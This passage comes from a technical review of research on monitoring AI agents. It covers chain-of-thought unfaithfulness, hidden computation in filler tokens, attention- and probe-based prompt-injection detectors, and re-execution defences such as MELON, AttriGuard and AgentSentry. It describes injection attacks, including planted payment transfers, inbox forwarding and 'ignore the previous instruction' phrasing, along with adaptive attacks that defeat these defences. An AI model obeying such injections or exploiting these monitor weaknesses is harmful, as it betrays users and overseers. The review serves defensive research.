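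An obvious explanation is that the model works on the question at the filler positions, where a monitor sees only counting. Baherwani and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-235B by stopping the filler from reading anything that came before it. In the main test, on multiplication with no worked examples in the prompt, the results were:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 57.3% |
| Filler | 60.9% |
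| Filler that cannot read any earlier text | 60.7% |

The filler positions never read the question, so hidden work on it there doesn't explain the gain in this test. The answer tokens could still read the question directly, and the filler may have helped by changing those tokens' position or how they divided their attention.

The result doesn't rule out hidden work in other settings. When Qwen3-235B had to count the variables in a piece of code, a probe on one late layer recovered the right count 70.0% of the time with animal names as filler and 56.0% of the time without filler. Guessing would give 20%. The masking tests covered only multiplication, and Baherwani and colleagues couldn't apply the mask to Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the larger gain, because they could access it only through an API.

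### When the model needs its reasoning

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested whether a monitor is safer on problems that the model can't solve without writing out its reasoning. It might be, since the reasoning can't be an excuse for an answer the model already had. They used hard tasks such as medical diagnosis, and counted reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without it.

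They then estimated how often a detail such as the patient's sex must have influenced the answer:

minimum share influenced = (rate with the detail − rate without it) / rate with the detail

If a model gives the correct diagnosis in 50% of runs with a detail in the prompt and 40% without it, the detail must have influenced at least 20% of the correct answers, and faithful reasoning should mention it at least that often. Among correct answers that needed reasoning, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% and a clinical detail at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never identified either as an influence. The method can't identify which individual answers the detail influenced, and it assumes that a detail with a sizeable effect is important enough to mention.

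Bürger and colleagues explain this by saying that a model may need written reasoning to reach an answer but not for a particular factor to influence that answer. To make a diagnosis, for example, a model may need several written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but take account of the patient's age in a single step as it answers. They expect monitoring to become reliable only when the influence itself takes many consecutive steps to work out.

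Duzan and Stickland provide some support for this. They added irrelevant details to everyday choices, such as a remark about an airline's labour practices, and a monitor caught only 12% of the cases where such a detail changed the model's choice. When the model had to connect several scattered facts before the detail could affect its choice, the monitor caught 51%. It still missed the rest, even though they had told it exactly which detail to look for.

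## Can attention patterns show that an agent is following an injected instruction?

An agent's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it, so checking where the model reads may be a better way to detect prompt injection. In the earlier example, an email contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox. Some attention heads may attend mainly to the user's request just before the agent writes its summary, but mainly to the injected instruction just before it forwards the mail.

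Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) built a detector on this idea in *Attention Tracker*. In Llama 3 8B, they found that the last token of the prompt gave the original instruction less attention when the accompanying data contained an attack. Types of attack with higher success rates lowered this attention further. The researchers call this drop the *distraction effect*.

### How Attention Tracker works

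Only some heads show the effect, so Hung and colleagues first choose which ones to watch. They give the model the instruction to say a random word, followed by one of 30 harmless sentences. They then repeat this with an attack added to each sentence, telling the model to ignore the previous instruction and say something else. For each head, they measure how much attention the last token gives to the original instruction, and keep the head if

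(μ_normal − 4σ_normal) − (μ_attack + 4σ_attack) > 0

where μ is the mean over the prompts and σ the standard deviation. Suppose a head's mean is 0.8 on normal prompts and 0.3 on attacked ones. If both standard deviations are 0.05, the head passes, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. If they are 0.07, it fails, because 0.52 is less than 0.58. The rule is strict and keeps only about 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B. In one test, these heads gave an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for all heads together.

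To check a new prompt, the detector computes a focus score for each chosen head, again from the last token:

focus = attention on instruction / (attention on instruction + attention on data)

It averages the scores and flags the prompt if the average falls below a threshold. (The formula in the original paper uses only the attention on the instruction, but the published code divides this by the total attention on the instruction and the data.) Suppose two heads are chosen. The first gives 0.12 of its attention to the instruction and 0.28 to the data, so its focus is 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3. The second gives 0.05 to the instruction and 0.20 to the data, so its focus is 0.2. The average is 0.25, so with a threshold of 0.5 the method would flag the prompt. The rest of the attention, which may go largely to an attention sink, doesn't affect the scores.

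The detector needs no extra run of the model, but it requires access to the attention weights and the exact point where the instruction ends and the data begins. Hung and colleagues tested it on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.99 to 1.00 on one set of short prompts and 0.97 to 0.99 on another. The researchers concluded that heads chosen with a few artificial sentences also work on other data and attacks.

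### Attacks that succeed and attacks that fail

Those tests counted every injection as an attack to detect, whether or not the model obeyed it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) separated the injections the model obeyed from those it didn't. Gupta and Tembey work at Operant AI, a security company, but none of the five methods they compared is their own.

Two of the other methods are probes. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, train a linear probe on the residual stream at the last token, using 10,000 clean passages and 10,000 with an instruction inserted. In its original form, the probe takes only the outside text as input, not the user's task, so it can detect an instruction but not whether it conflicts with the task. In their own tests, it wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean inputs and missed 1.4% of attacks on average. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in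 *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, train an *exposure probe* on agent runs to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injection.

The other two methods are a *role probe*, which measures how far the model represents outside text as if it were a system message, and the *Jacobian lens*, which translates internal states into words. Gupta and Tembey used the lens to look for concepts such as "injection" and "fraud". Their version of the lens also uses the first 20 tokens of the response, so it can't block an attack before the model starts writing.

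They tested all five methods on the same prompts with two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Each prompt had a trusted task under the label "Task" and a document under the label "External content". There were 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same layout. An AI judge counted an attack as successful only if the model's response visibly carried out the injected instruction. By this standard, 800 attacks succeeded against Qwen and 569 against Gemma. The table shows how well each method separated successful and failed attacks from the harmless prompts, measured by AUROC.

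| Method | What it measures | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving from the task to the document | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | Recent exposure to an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | Document text resembling a system message | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
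| PIShield | Presence of an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Jacobian lens | Attack-related concepts | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

Attention Tracker was the best of the five methods on successful attacks in both models. Over all attacks, though, it scored only 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma, ranking third and fourth respectively. An operator who wants to know whether a document contains an injection would do better with another method, such as PIShield on Gemma.

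### Why the two kinds of signal part

Two attacks from the Qwen set help explain the difference. One, hidden in meeting notes, told the model to ignore all previous instructions and enter "unrestricted expert mode". The model declined and offered a summary of the meeting. The other looked like an internal note in a support ticket. It asked for administrator addresses and account-naming rules instead of a normal summary, and the model supplied them.

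The first attack is easy to recognise as an injection, which gives a presence probe a strong signal but also makes it easier for the model to refuse. The second looks like ordinary office text, so the presence signal may be weak even though the model obeys. PIShield's scores on Qwen fit this pattern, averaging 0.856 for failed attacks and 0.594 for successful ones.

Attention Tracker shows the reverse, with average AUROCs of 0.475 for failed attacks and 0.808 for successful ones. Gupta and Tembey subtract the focus score from one, so a higher score means more suspicious. To carry out an injected instruction, the model needs information from the document that contains it, so the last token probably reads more from that document. If the model ignores the injection, its attention is less likely to differ from what it would be with a harmless document. We would therefore expect a signal of diversion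 to have a low AUROC on failed attacks, which is a weakness only if the monitor is supposed to find those attacks too.

The exposure probe fits this account less well, because it did better on successful attacks even though its training labels mark whether an injection was present. Gupta and Tembey suggest that this is because it reads the model's state just before the response, but PIShield does too. They also trained the exposure probe on agent runs and then applied it to single prompts, which may have changed what it detects.

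Besides attention patterns, probes can also detect whether an injection succeeded, and they do so fairly well when their training labels record success. Gupta and Tembey cite *BASIS* (2026), which trained separate probes for the presence of an injection and for a resulting breach. The presence probe detected injections perfectly but had an AUROC of only 0.707 for predicting which of them would cause a breach. The breach probe reached 0.953.

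Successful and failed attacks also differ in wording, length and type, and any of these could affect the scores. Gupta and Tembey increased the number of successes by replacing some failed attacks with stronger versions, which added a line telling the model to treat the embedded instruction as "the controlling request". The stronger versions made up 234 of Gemma's 569 successes and 53 of Qwen's 800. Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks was about the same in both models, so the added line is probably not the main reason for it. But attention weights don't measure influence, and Gupta and Tembey didn't test whether editing the attention would make the attacks fail.

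Experiments that edit a model's internal states provide evidence that detecting an attack and obeying it are separate. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a probe to detect attacks in Qwen3-4B as early as the first layer. They then took prompts where the model obeyed the attack and replaced the last token's state with the average state from attacks it had resisted. This had little effect up to layer 18 but stopped about 90% of the attacks at layer 24 of 36. Most of these attacks came directly from the user. Results were mixed for instructions hidden in retrieved documents, and editing a single token's state did not control the model's behavior in longer agent runs.

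*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar order in Qwen models. A probe could distinguish instructions from data at an earlier layer than the one where editing that distinction strongly changed which tool the model chose. In agent runs, edits at the injected text or just before the action made attacks succeed less often, but edits at random positions had little effect.

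### Agents that recognise the risk and proceed

Dong and colleagues examined how an agent behaves after its internal state shows exposure to an attack. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which simulated agents do banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material they read. Across eight models of 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, their best probes had an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979 on attacks, tasks and system prompts all absent from training.

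They then looked at 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and the probe had flagged it. A second AI model read the agent's reasoning and its next action, and sorted the turns into three groups:

| What the agent did | Share of flagged turns |
|---|---|
| Recognised the risk in its reasoning but gave no successful defence | 47.0% |
| Never discussed the risk | 30.9% |
| Recognised the risk and acted safely | 22.1% |

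These figures come from the most vulnerable of the eight models on two of the hardest settings, so other agents may well do better. Still, they show that a correct alarm about exposure can do little to help predict the agent's next action. Dong and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether an attack would eventually succeed. On held-out tests of Qwen3-8B, these scored 0.825 to 0.891, below the exposure probes' 0.959 to 0.976. A single state may come too early to predict the outcome, because the agent can change course later.

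A presence signal can still protect an agent if it triggers a defence. When the exposure probe fired, Dong and colleagues inserted a short warning about injections at the start of the model's reasoning, and kept doing so for the next three turns. This cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. The agent completed 69.1% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 65.6% without the defence and 54.3% when the warning appeared at every turn. The probe helped mainly by keeping the warning out of most harmless turns.

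### Long tool outputs

Attention monitors would be most useful in agents, but they have performed much worse there. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) fixed a bug in Attention Tracker's original code that had misplaced the boundary between instruction and data. They then ran it on the five models from the original study, using the same kind of artificial sentences to choose the attention heads. Kawasaki works at HiddenLayer, a security company that sponsored the research.

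The average AUROC was 0.97 on one of the original sets of short prompts, close to the published result, but only 0.57 on AgentDojo. Four of the five models scored between 0.39 and 0.59 on AgentDojo, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, while Gemma 2 9B reached 0.83. The average was 0.72 on InjecAgent, which covers a range of tools, and 0.89 on LLMail-Inject, which simulates an email assistant.

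Kawasaki and Lee attribute the failure mainly to long, structured tool outputs. The formula for the focus score shows how length could cause it. Suppose the instruction has 20 tokens and *e* raised to each token's attention score is 5, for a total of 100. A short document has 100 tokens at 0.5 each, for a total of 50, and the injection has 30 tokens at 5 each, for a total of 150.

| Document | Focus without the injection | Focus with the injection |
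|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 100 / 150 = 0.67 | 100 / 300 = 0.33 |
| 2,000 tokens | 100 / 1,100 = 0.09 | 100 / 1,250 = 0.08 |

The long document lowers the score far more than the attack does. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the document with or without an injection. Another threshold wouldn't help much if tool outputs vary widely in length, because a long harmless output could still score lower than a short malicious one.

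Real heads don't give every token in a document the same score, and Hung and colleagues found only a small drop when they lengthened the data for Llama 3. But when Zou and colleagues compared Attention Tracker with PIShield at a fixed threshold, Attention Tracker flagged 98% to 99% of clean inputs in two sets of long documents and almost none in four sets of short ones. It missed 53% to 100% of the injections in the attacked versions of the short sets. A fixed threshold can evidently become useless when the kind of input changes.

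### Giving every head a weight

Kawasaki and Lee propose a replacement called *AttnDA*. It uses the same focus scores but includes every head, and gives each one a weight based on how reliably its focus changes under attack. Leaving out a small correction, the weight is

w = (mean focus under attack − mean normal focus) / (variance under attack + normal variance)

The detector multiplies each head's focus by that head's weight and sums the results. A higher total is more suspicious. If both variances are 0.01, a head whose focus falls from 0.6 to 0.4 under attack gets a weight of −10, and one whose focus rises from 0.3 to 0.35 gets 2.5.

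Attention Tracker discards the second head because it keeps only heads whose attention to the user's instruction falls under attack. In Qwen2-1.5B on AgentDojo, 41.7% of heads gave that instruction a larger share of their attention under attack, so the distraction effect is not a general rule about how attention responds to an injection.

The new classifier works well on AgentDojo only if it is trained on data from AgentDojo. The table shows average AUROC on AgentDojo across the five models.

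| Data used to choose or weight the heads | Attention Tracker | AttnDA |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Short prompts | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| InjecAgent | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AgentDojo | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Over all twelve combinations of different training and test sets, AttnDA averaged 0.79 and Attention Tracker 0.75. Kawasaki and Lee measured the improvement from 0.62 to 0.94 with only 51 AgentDojo samples for training and testing combined. They estimate that the true average could be as low as 0.84, and that estimate doesn't include the uncertainty from such a small training set.

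Kawasaki and Lee also trained a probe on the models' internal states, and it transferred worse than either attention method, averaging 0.58. This is weak evidence that attention patterns transfer better than content, because the probe read only the last layer, which Zou and colleagues found was not the best one for detecting injections. Dong and colleagues' probes, trained on tens of thousands of examples, did transfer well.

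### Reconciling 0.95 with 0.57

Gupta and Tembey's best figure for Attention Tracker, 0.949, is for successful attacks only. Kawasaki and Lee counted every injection, so the fairer comparison is with Gupta and Tembey's results for all attacks, 0.794 and 0.707. This comparison removes much of the disagreement. If most of the AgentDojo injections failed, we would expect a score nearer the 0.636 and 0.691 that Gupta and Tembey found for failed attacks.

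The prompts probably explain much of the rest. Gupta and Tembey used a single prompt that clearly labeled the task and the document, and the examples they print are mostly short records such as tickets and log entries. AgentDojo inserts its attacks into tool outputs, where one planted line can appear among pages of transactions or messages. The models also differ: Gupta and Tembey used two models released in 2026, with 26 and 35 billion parameters, while Kawasaki and Lee used only the older, smaller models from the original study.

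Neither study sorted attacks on long agent runs by whether they succeeded, so we don't know whether Attention Tracker would do better there if only successful attacks were counted. The evidence so far supports using it to detect successful injections in prompts like Gupta and Tembey's. For an agent that reads long tool outputs, an operator would need to use examples from that agent to choose or weight the attention heads, then measure the false alarms again.

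### Probes that learn the conversation

The high scores of presence probes on AgentDojo also call for some caution. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) noticed a problem with how these probes are usually trained and tested. The positive examples are moments when an agent has just read an injection, and the negative examples are other moments in the same attacked runs. Besides the injection, the two groups therefore differ in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read.

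A classifier trained on seven numbers that describe only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, without using the words or any data from the model. Testing on held-out attacks doesn't expose this shortcut, because the test data has the same differences in position and length.

Kale and Vishwanath then tested probes on harder cases. One was a *clean twin*, the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. Another was a *look-alike*, a harmless notice formatted like an attack. They also tried harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They trained one probe the standard way, following Dong and colleagues, and another on data that also included clean runs, look-alikes and attacks in plain text. The table shows how often each probe raised an alarm at its default threshold, as the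 median across six open models.

| Test case | Standard, familiar applications | With added data, familiar applications | Standard, new applications | With added data, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The standard probe had learned something about injections, since it still ranked a real attack above its clean counterpart 87% of the time in familiar applications. But much of its response depended on the point in the conversation or the formatting. The added data removed most of the false alarms but also made the probe miss many more plain-text attacks in new applications.

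These false alarms cost money when a probe decides which tool results go to a slower check. If 1% of tool results contain an attack, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million to that check in familiar applications, and the improved one would send 74,000. When Kale and Vishwanath used a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of normal tool results from the training applications, both probes sent about the same number. At that threshold, the standard probe caught 79% of successful attacks in familiar applications and the improved one caught 95%, but most of that gain came from a different way of fitting the classifier rather than from the new data.

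Attention Tracker should be tested the same way, since its score also depends on the length of the data. Gupta and Tembey's harmless prompts share the layout of the attacks but contain different documents, so they are not clean twins. The LLMail-Inject emails come closer, because Kawasaki and Lee made the harmless versions by having a language model remove only the injection from each attack. Attention Tracker's average of 0.89 on these emails is some evidence that it responds to the injection itself, although removing the injection also shortens the email.

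All of these monitors are likely to weaken against an attacker who knows how they work, as a probe did in one of Wen and colleagues' tests. An operator could use a presence probe to pick out suspicious tool results, rank them with an attention score by how likely the agent is to obey them, and send the highest-ranked ones to a slower check, such as rerunning the agent without the suspect text.

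## Can re-running an agent without an input show what drove its action?

An overseer can test what an agent's actions depend on without looking inside the model. In *counterfactual re-execution*, the overseer saves the agent's state just before an action, then removes, masks or weakens one input, runs the step again, and checks whether the agent proposes the same action. The system records the proposed action but doesn't carry it out. The method uses only the agent's inputs and outputs, so it also works on closed models available through an API.

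### Paying a bill

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's plumbing invoice. The invoice says that £240 is due, and the agent should take that figure from it. But an attacker has added a line telling the agent to send £900 to another account first. The invoice may supply the amount, but it must not supply a new task. The agent proposes both payments, and the overseer tries three re-runs. Ideally, the results would be:

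| Re-run | Payment of £240 | Transfer of £900 |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice deleted | Disappears | Disappears |
| User's request hidden, invoice kept | Disappears | Appears |
| Request kept, invoice rewritten as plain facts | Appears | Disappears |

Deleting the invoice shows only that both payments depend on it, as the legitimate one should. The other two re-runs distinguish between the payments. Hiding the request tests whether the invoice alone is enough to produce an action. Rewriting the invoice to remove the attacker's order tests whether the request and the facts are enough. Deletion closes a route, like attention knockout in the earlier experiments, while rewriting leaves the route open and changes the content.

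### Hiding the user's request

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a defence on the second re-run. Before the agent carries out a tool call, MELON starts a masked run, which keeps everything the tools have returned so far but replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt: "Summarize the provided content. If there are any instructions, execute them." MELON stores the tool calls from all the masked runs and stops the agent if a real call is too similar to any of them.

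MELON keeps the earlier masked calls because the two runs may act in a different order. In the masked run, the agent might send the £900 immediately, while in the real run it pays the plumber first. MELON also ignores the text around the calls, which usually differs even when both runs make the same transfer. When Zhu and colleagues compared whole responses instead, the success rate of their strongest attack rose from 0.95% to 17.3%.

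In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 16.1% to 0.2%. But the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks (68.0%, down from 80.4%) and fewer of the user's tasks during attacks (58.8%, down from 69.1%). Repeating the user's request in the prompt recovered much of this loss. The agent then completed 76.3% of ordinary tasks and 68.7% of the user's tasks during attacks, with an attack success rate of 0.3%. The masked runs roughly double the number of model calls.

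MELON wrongly interrupted 9 of 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues regard these as real security risks rather than errors, though a user who wrote the list would probably disagree. An invoice with the line "please pay £240 by Friday" could cause a similar false alarm, because the agent might also make that payment in the masked run.

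Of 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models, 48 worked through the agent's reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. MELON missed these because it checks only tool calls. In another 10, the agent in the original run reused information it already had, while the masked run called a tool to fetch it again, so the calls didn't match.

The paper's title describes the defence as provable. The proof concerns a version that averages the similarity scores from n masked runs, each with a different neutral prompt. If attacks have an average similarity of μ and the alarm threshold is θ, then

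chance of missing an attack ≤ exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and 100 masked runs, the bound is about 0.03%. But this requires a hundred extra runs per step, and the bound assumes that their errors are independent, whereas an attack that works through the reply alone would get past all hundred.

### Weakening what the tools return

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's request and weakens the outside material, as in the third re-run. A second language model rewrites each tool result, turning structured data into sentences and commands into descriptions. For example, an order to send a report becomes a statement that the text calls for sending it. A stronger setting also tones down claims that an action is necessary. The agent then repeats the current step with the rewritten results.

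What they would like to measure is the *control effect* of the tool results on a call c:

control effect = log p(c | original results) − log p(c | results without control)

Suppose the £900 transfer has a probability of 0.9 with the original invoice and 0.01 with the rewritten one. Its control effect is log 90, or about 4.5. If the £240 payment goes from 0.9 to 0.85, its control effect is only 0.06. Commercial APIs don't expose these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks whether the call appears again in a single re-run. A call with the same function and arguments passes. If only the arguments differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's task. If the call fails this check, AttriGuard blocks it and tells the agent to continue with the original task.

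He and colleagues also tried giving the agent only the rewritten results, which would avoid the second run. This stopped all attacks in their test on GPT-4.1-mini, but the agent completed 61.8% of ordinary tasks instead of 70.6%. Rewriting can remove details the agent needs, so AttriGuard uses the rewritten text only for the check.

On AgentDojo, AttriGuard cut the success rate of the standard attacks from 16.9% to zero with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15.5% to zero with Llama 3.3 70B. Ordinary task completion rose from 57.6% to 67.4% on Gemini but fell from 59.8% to 54.4% on Llama. Each task took almost three times as long. These figures exclude the 62 attack cases, out of 944, in which the attacker needed no tool call or the user had explicitly left the decision to outside material.

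They then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 tasks. Against MELON on Gemini, the attacker's success rate rose from zero to 82.0%. An attacker could, for example, write an instruction that applies only if the user has asked for a payment, so the masked run has nothing to carry out. Against AttriGuard, the attacker succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini and 9.8% on Llama. He and colleagues used the stronger rewriting setting in this test and the milder one for the main results, so the two sets of figures describe slightly different defences.

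### Re-running when a tool returns

MELON stops the whole task when it detects an attack. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, try to remove the attacker's instruction and let the agent carry on. (Agent-Sentry, with a hyphen, is a separate system by other researchers.)

AgentSentry runs its test each time a tool returns a result, before the agent acts on it. It first replaces the user's request with a question about whether the result contains anything meant to control the agent, and has the model quote any such passages. It then deletes those passages to make a cleaned version of the result. AgentSentry can run the agent on either version, with either the user's request or the question. The main alarm goes off only if cleaning the result removes both the action the agent proposed under the user's request and the action it proposed under the question. Two further rules check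 for gradual shifts over three tool results and for planted actions that the agent proposes only later.

In one example, the user asks for a lunch appointment, and a calendar entry contains an order to forward the user's unread email. AgentSentry detects the order after the first tool result. But the agent's next two proposals are to look up a contact and create the appointment, and it still makes both when re-run without the order, so AgentSentry allows them. The third proposal is to read the unread email. The agent doesn't propose this when re-run without the order, so it continues from the calendar entry with the order removed and finishes the appointment.

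None of 949 AgentDojo attacks on the defended agent succeeded with any of the three models tested, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.39% for each model. On Qwen3-Max, the undefended agent completed 57.7% of the user's tasks during attacks, and the defended one completed 82.5%. On ordinary tasks, the defence lowered completion from 85.6% to 80.4%, and raised the average number of model calls from 4.5 to 8.0 and the time from 17 to 38 seconds. In a test on office tasks, stopping at each alarm instead of continuing was just as secure, but it reduced task completion under attack from 92.3% to 55.4%.

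These results come from the developers of each defence, and they look worse in tests by other groups. Zhang and colleagues found that 1.5% to 7.3% of attacks got past AttriGuard, depending on the model, and that it interfered with 21% to 26% of ordinary tasks. He and colleagues found that 10.5% of attacks got past MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, where Zhu and colleagues had reported 1.3%. The tests used different attacks and excluded different cases, so this doesn't prove that anyone's figures are wrong. No independent group has yet compared all three defences.

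All three defences also have trouble with false facts. If the fraudster changes only the plumber's account number, the invoice contains no new task, and the agent pays the right amount to the wrong person. In a test of attacks designed against AgentSentry, 19 worked on the undefended agent, and the 2 of those that still worked with the defence both supplied a false recipient as ordinary data. Preventing this requires checking the account number against a trusted record, or labelling data with its source and keeping the labels attached as the data moves through the system.

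### Influence without an instruction

What an agent reads can also change its decision without containing an order or a false fact about the choice. *Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested this with 24 everyday work decisions, such as whether to check something once more. Before the question, the model read an account of things going either badly or well, while the facts of the decision stayed the same.

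Without an account, eight models chose the less cautious option 43.4% of the time on average. The rate fell by 24.6 percentage points after a bad account and rose by 25.3 after a good one. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 50.5% to about 0.5% after the bad accounts.

Those choices have no right answer, and someone might reasonably become more careful after reading about failures. Zheng and colleagues therefore also asked five models to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. Reviews of features outside the list, such as packaging, more than doubled the probability of a wrong choice. It hardly mattered whether the reviews were positive or negative. Praise for the wrong product raised the probability of choosing it by 19.2 points, and criticism raised it by 17.1.

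The three defences would probably miss this kind of influence. A review of the packaging contains no instruction for MELON's masked run to carry out or for AgentSentry to delete. AttriGuard's rewriting would keep most of the review's content, so the agent could make the same wrong choice in the re-run. Deleting the review would reveal the effect, but only if the overseer already suspected the review.

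Telling the models to evaluate the material critically reduced the effect of bad accounts by about 37%, but slightly increased the effect of good ones. Presenting the material as a tool result instead of a user's document didn't reliably help. Zheng and colleagues suggest separating research from the decision. One step would gather the relevant facts and their sources, and a model would then decide in a fresh context containing only these and the user's criteria. They haven't tested this, and they point out that the first step could omit or distort something important.

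### How many re-runs are enough?

Zheng and colleagues could measure these shifts because they compared many answers or calculated probabilities. A single re-run is much less informative. Say a good account raises the chance of the less cautious choice from 43% to 68%, close to the average they found. If an overseer runs the agent once with the account and once without it, the results will differ in the expected direction 39% of the time, match 47% of the time, and differ in the opposite direction 14% of the time. Detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 60 runs of each version.

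An injected transfer is easier to test because removing the input may take it from almost certain to almost impossible. The defences can therefore use one re-run per condition, although random variation still affects them. He and colleagues set their models to give the most repeatable output and still saw occasional differences, which they attribute mainly to API providers sending requests to different systems.

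False blocks become more likely in long tasks. If a legitimate call has a 1% chance of failing to reappear in the re-run, a task with 18 calls has about a 17% chance of at least one false block. AttriGuard's largest loss of ordinary work, about 20% with Llama, was on travel tasks, which can need that many calls. Tolerating small differences in the calls' arguments helps. When He and colleagues required an exact match on GPT-4.1-mini, ordinary task completion fell from 70.6% to 64.7%.

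### Two inputs that would each suffice

Suppose the plumber's invoice and a reminder email both say that £240 is due. If the overseer removes the invoice, the agent still pays, and if the overseer removes the email, it still pays. Taken separately, the two re-runs suggest that neither document mattered. The overseer has to remove both to see that the payment depends on them:

| Documents kept | Payment if either is enough | Payment if both are needed |
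|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | Yes |
| One | Yes | No |
| Neither | No | No |

Checking every combination of documents quickly becomes impractical, since ten documents would need 1,024 runs. MELON keeps all the tool results together and AttriGuard weakens them all, so both avoid this problem for repeated injections. For the same reason, neither can identify which document was responsible.

It is harder to tell what drove an action when the user's request and the injected text each make it reasonable. All the attacks that beat AttriGuard in the adaptive test were of this kind, and all aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The attacker needed only to mention that the site had more information. An agent doing research might well follow such a hint, so the visits still happened after the rewriting. The re-run correctly showed that the visit didn't need a command, but the site could still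 be unsafe.

### Causes many steps back

An injected line may affect an action long after the agent read it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, collected 1,351 records of agents at work and labelled the earlier step that was the main cause of a given action or refusal. They then tested how often a *leave-one-out* method would choose the same step. The method removes one earlier step at a time and measures how much less likely the action becomes:

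score of a step = log p(action | full history) − log p(action | history without that step)

(They average the log-probability over the tokens of the action, so that long actions don't get larger scores.) The labelled cause ranked first in 53.7% of cases. The result depended heavily on how far back it was:

| Behaviour | Cause in the step just before | Cause two or more steps back |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | 85.2% | 36.8% |
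| Refusal for safety | 94.6% | 44.6% |
| Intended task | 100% | 12.0% |

The 100% means little, because in those cases the only earlier steps were the system's instructions and the user's request. Chen and colleagues suggest that steps between the cause and the action offer competing explanations. Those steps may also contain copies of the cause. If the agent has written "next, send £900" in its notes, the transfer may still appear likely after the invoice is deleted, because the note remains.

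AttriGuard has the same weakness because its re-run repeats the agent's earlier actions word for word. AgentSentry repairs what a tool has just returned, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that traces of the attack can remain elsewhere in the agent's state. They tested 96 longer tasks in which the attack waited for a later trigger, stayed in the agent's memory or arrived in several pieces. Eleven attacks succeeded against AgentSentry and 71 against AttriGuard.

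An overseer could instead return to the point where the agent first read the invoice and let it redo every step from there. This would remove the copies, but the two runs could then differ for reasons unrelated to the invoice. He and colleagues reuse the earlier actions to avoid this.

### How far attributors agree with annotators

The labels in these benchmarks are also open to question. Chen and colleagues had a language model help with the labelling, and they acknowledge that some records have other plausible explanations, so a method that disagrees with a label isn't always wrong.

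Liu and colleagues remove some of this ambiguity by making the auditor's question part of the input. Their benchmark has 1,396 questions about which policy an action was based on, where one of its details came from, how a failure spread, or what led to unsafe behaviour. Each question has one labelled source. GPT-5.6 proposed the labels and people checked them. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of a shared sample, though approving a proposed source is easier than finding the same one independently.

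The method gives the history to a small open model instead of re-running the agent. It compares the agent's action with an alternative that lacks the detail in question, such as a cancellation without the specific reservation number. It then uses gradients to find which parts of the history most affect the small model's preference between the two. It also gives more weight to words related to the auditor's question. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass through the small model, while leave-one-out needs about 41 forward passes on average.

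A system that combines three small models named the labelled source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models Liu and colleagues tested. Leave-one-out scored between 32% and 45%, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to it because it received no question. The choice of question matters. When they replaced the question in 40 records with one about a different aspect of the same action, the average reciprocal rank of the original source (1 if always first, 0.5 if always second) fell from 0.67 to 0.36.

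An accuracy of 64.5% is too low to settle a dispute about why an agent moved someone's money, but ranking the steps can reduce the number of re-runs needed. The best of the three small models ranked the labelled source among the top three steps 77% of the time. An auditor could re-run the agent, removing each of those three steps in turn, and then remove all three together in case any one of them would have been enough to cause the action.

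## Can sources be labelled and their influence tracked through an agent?

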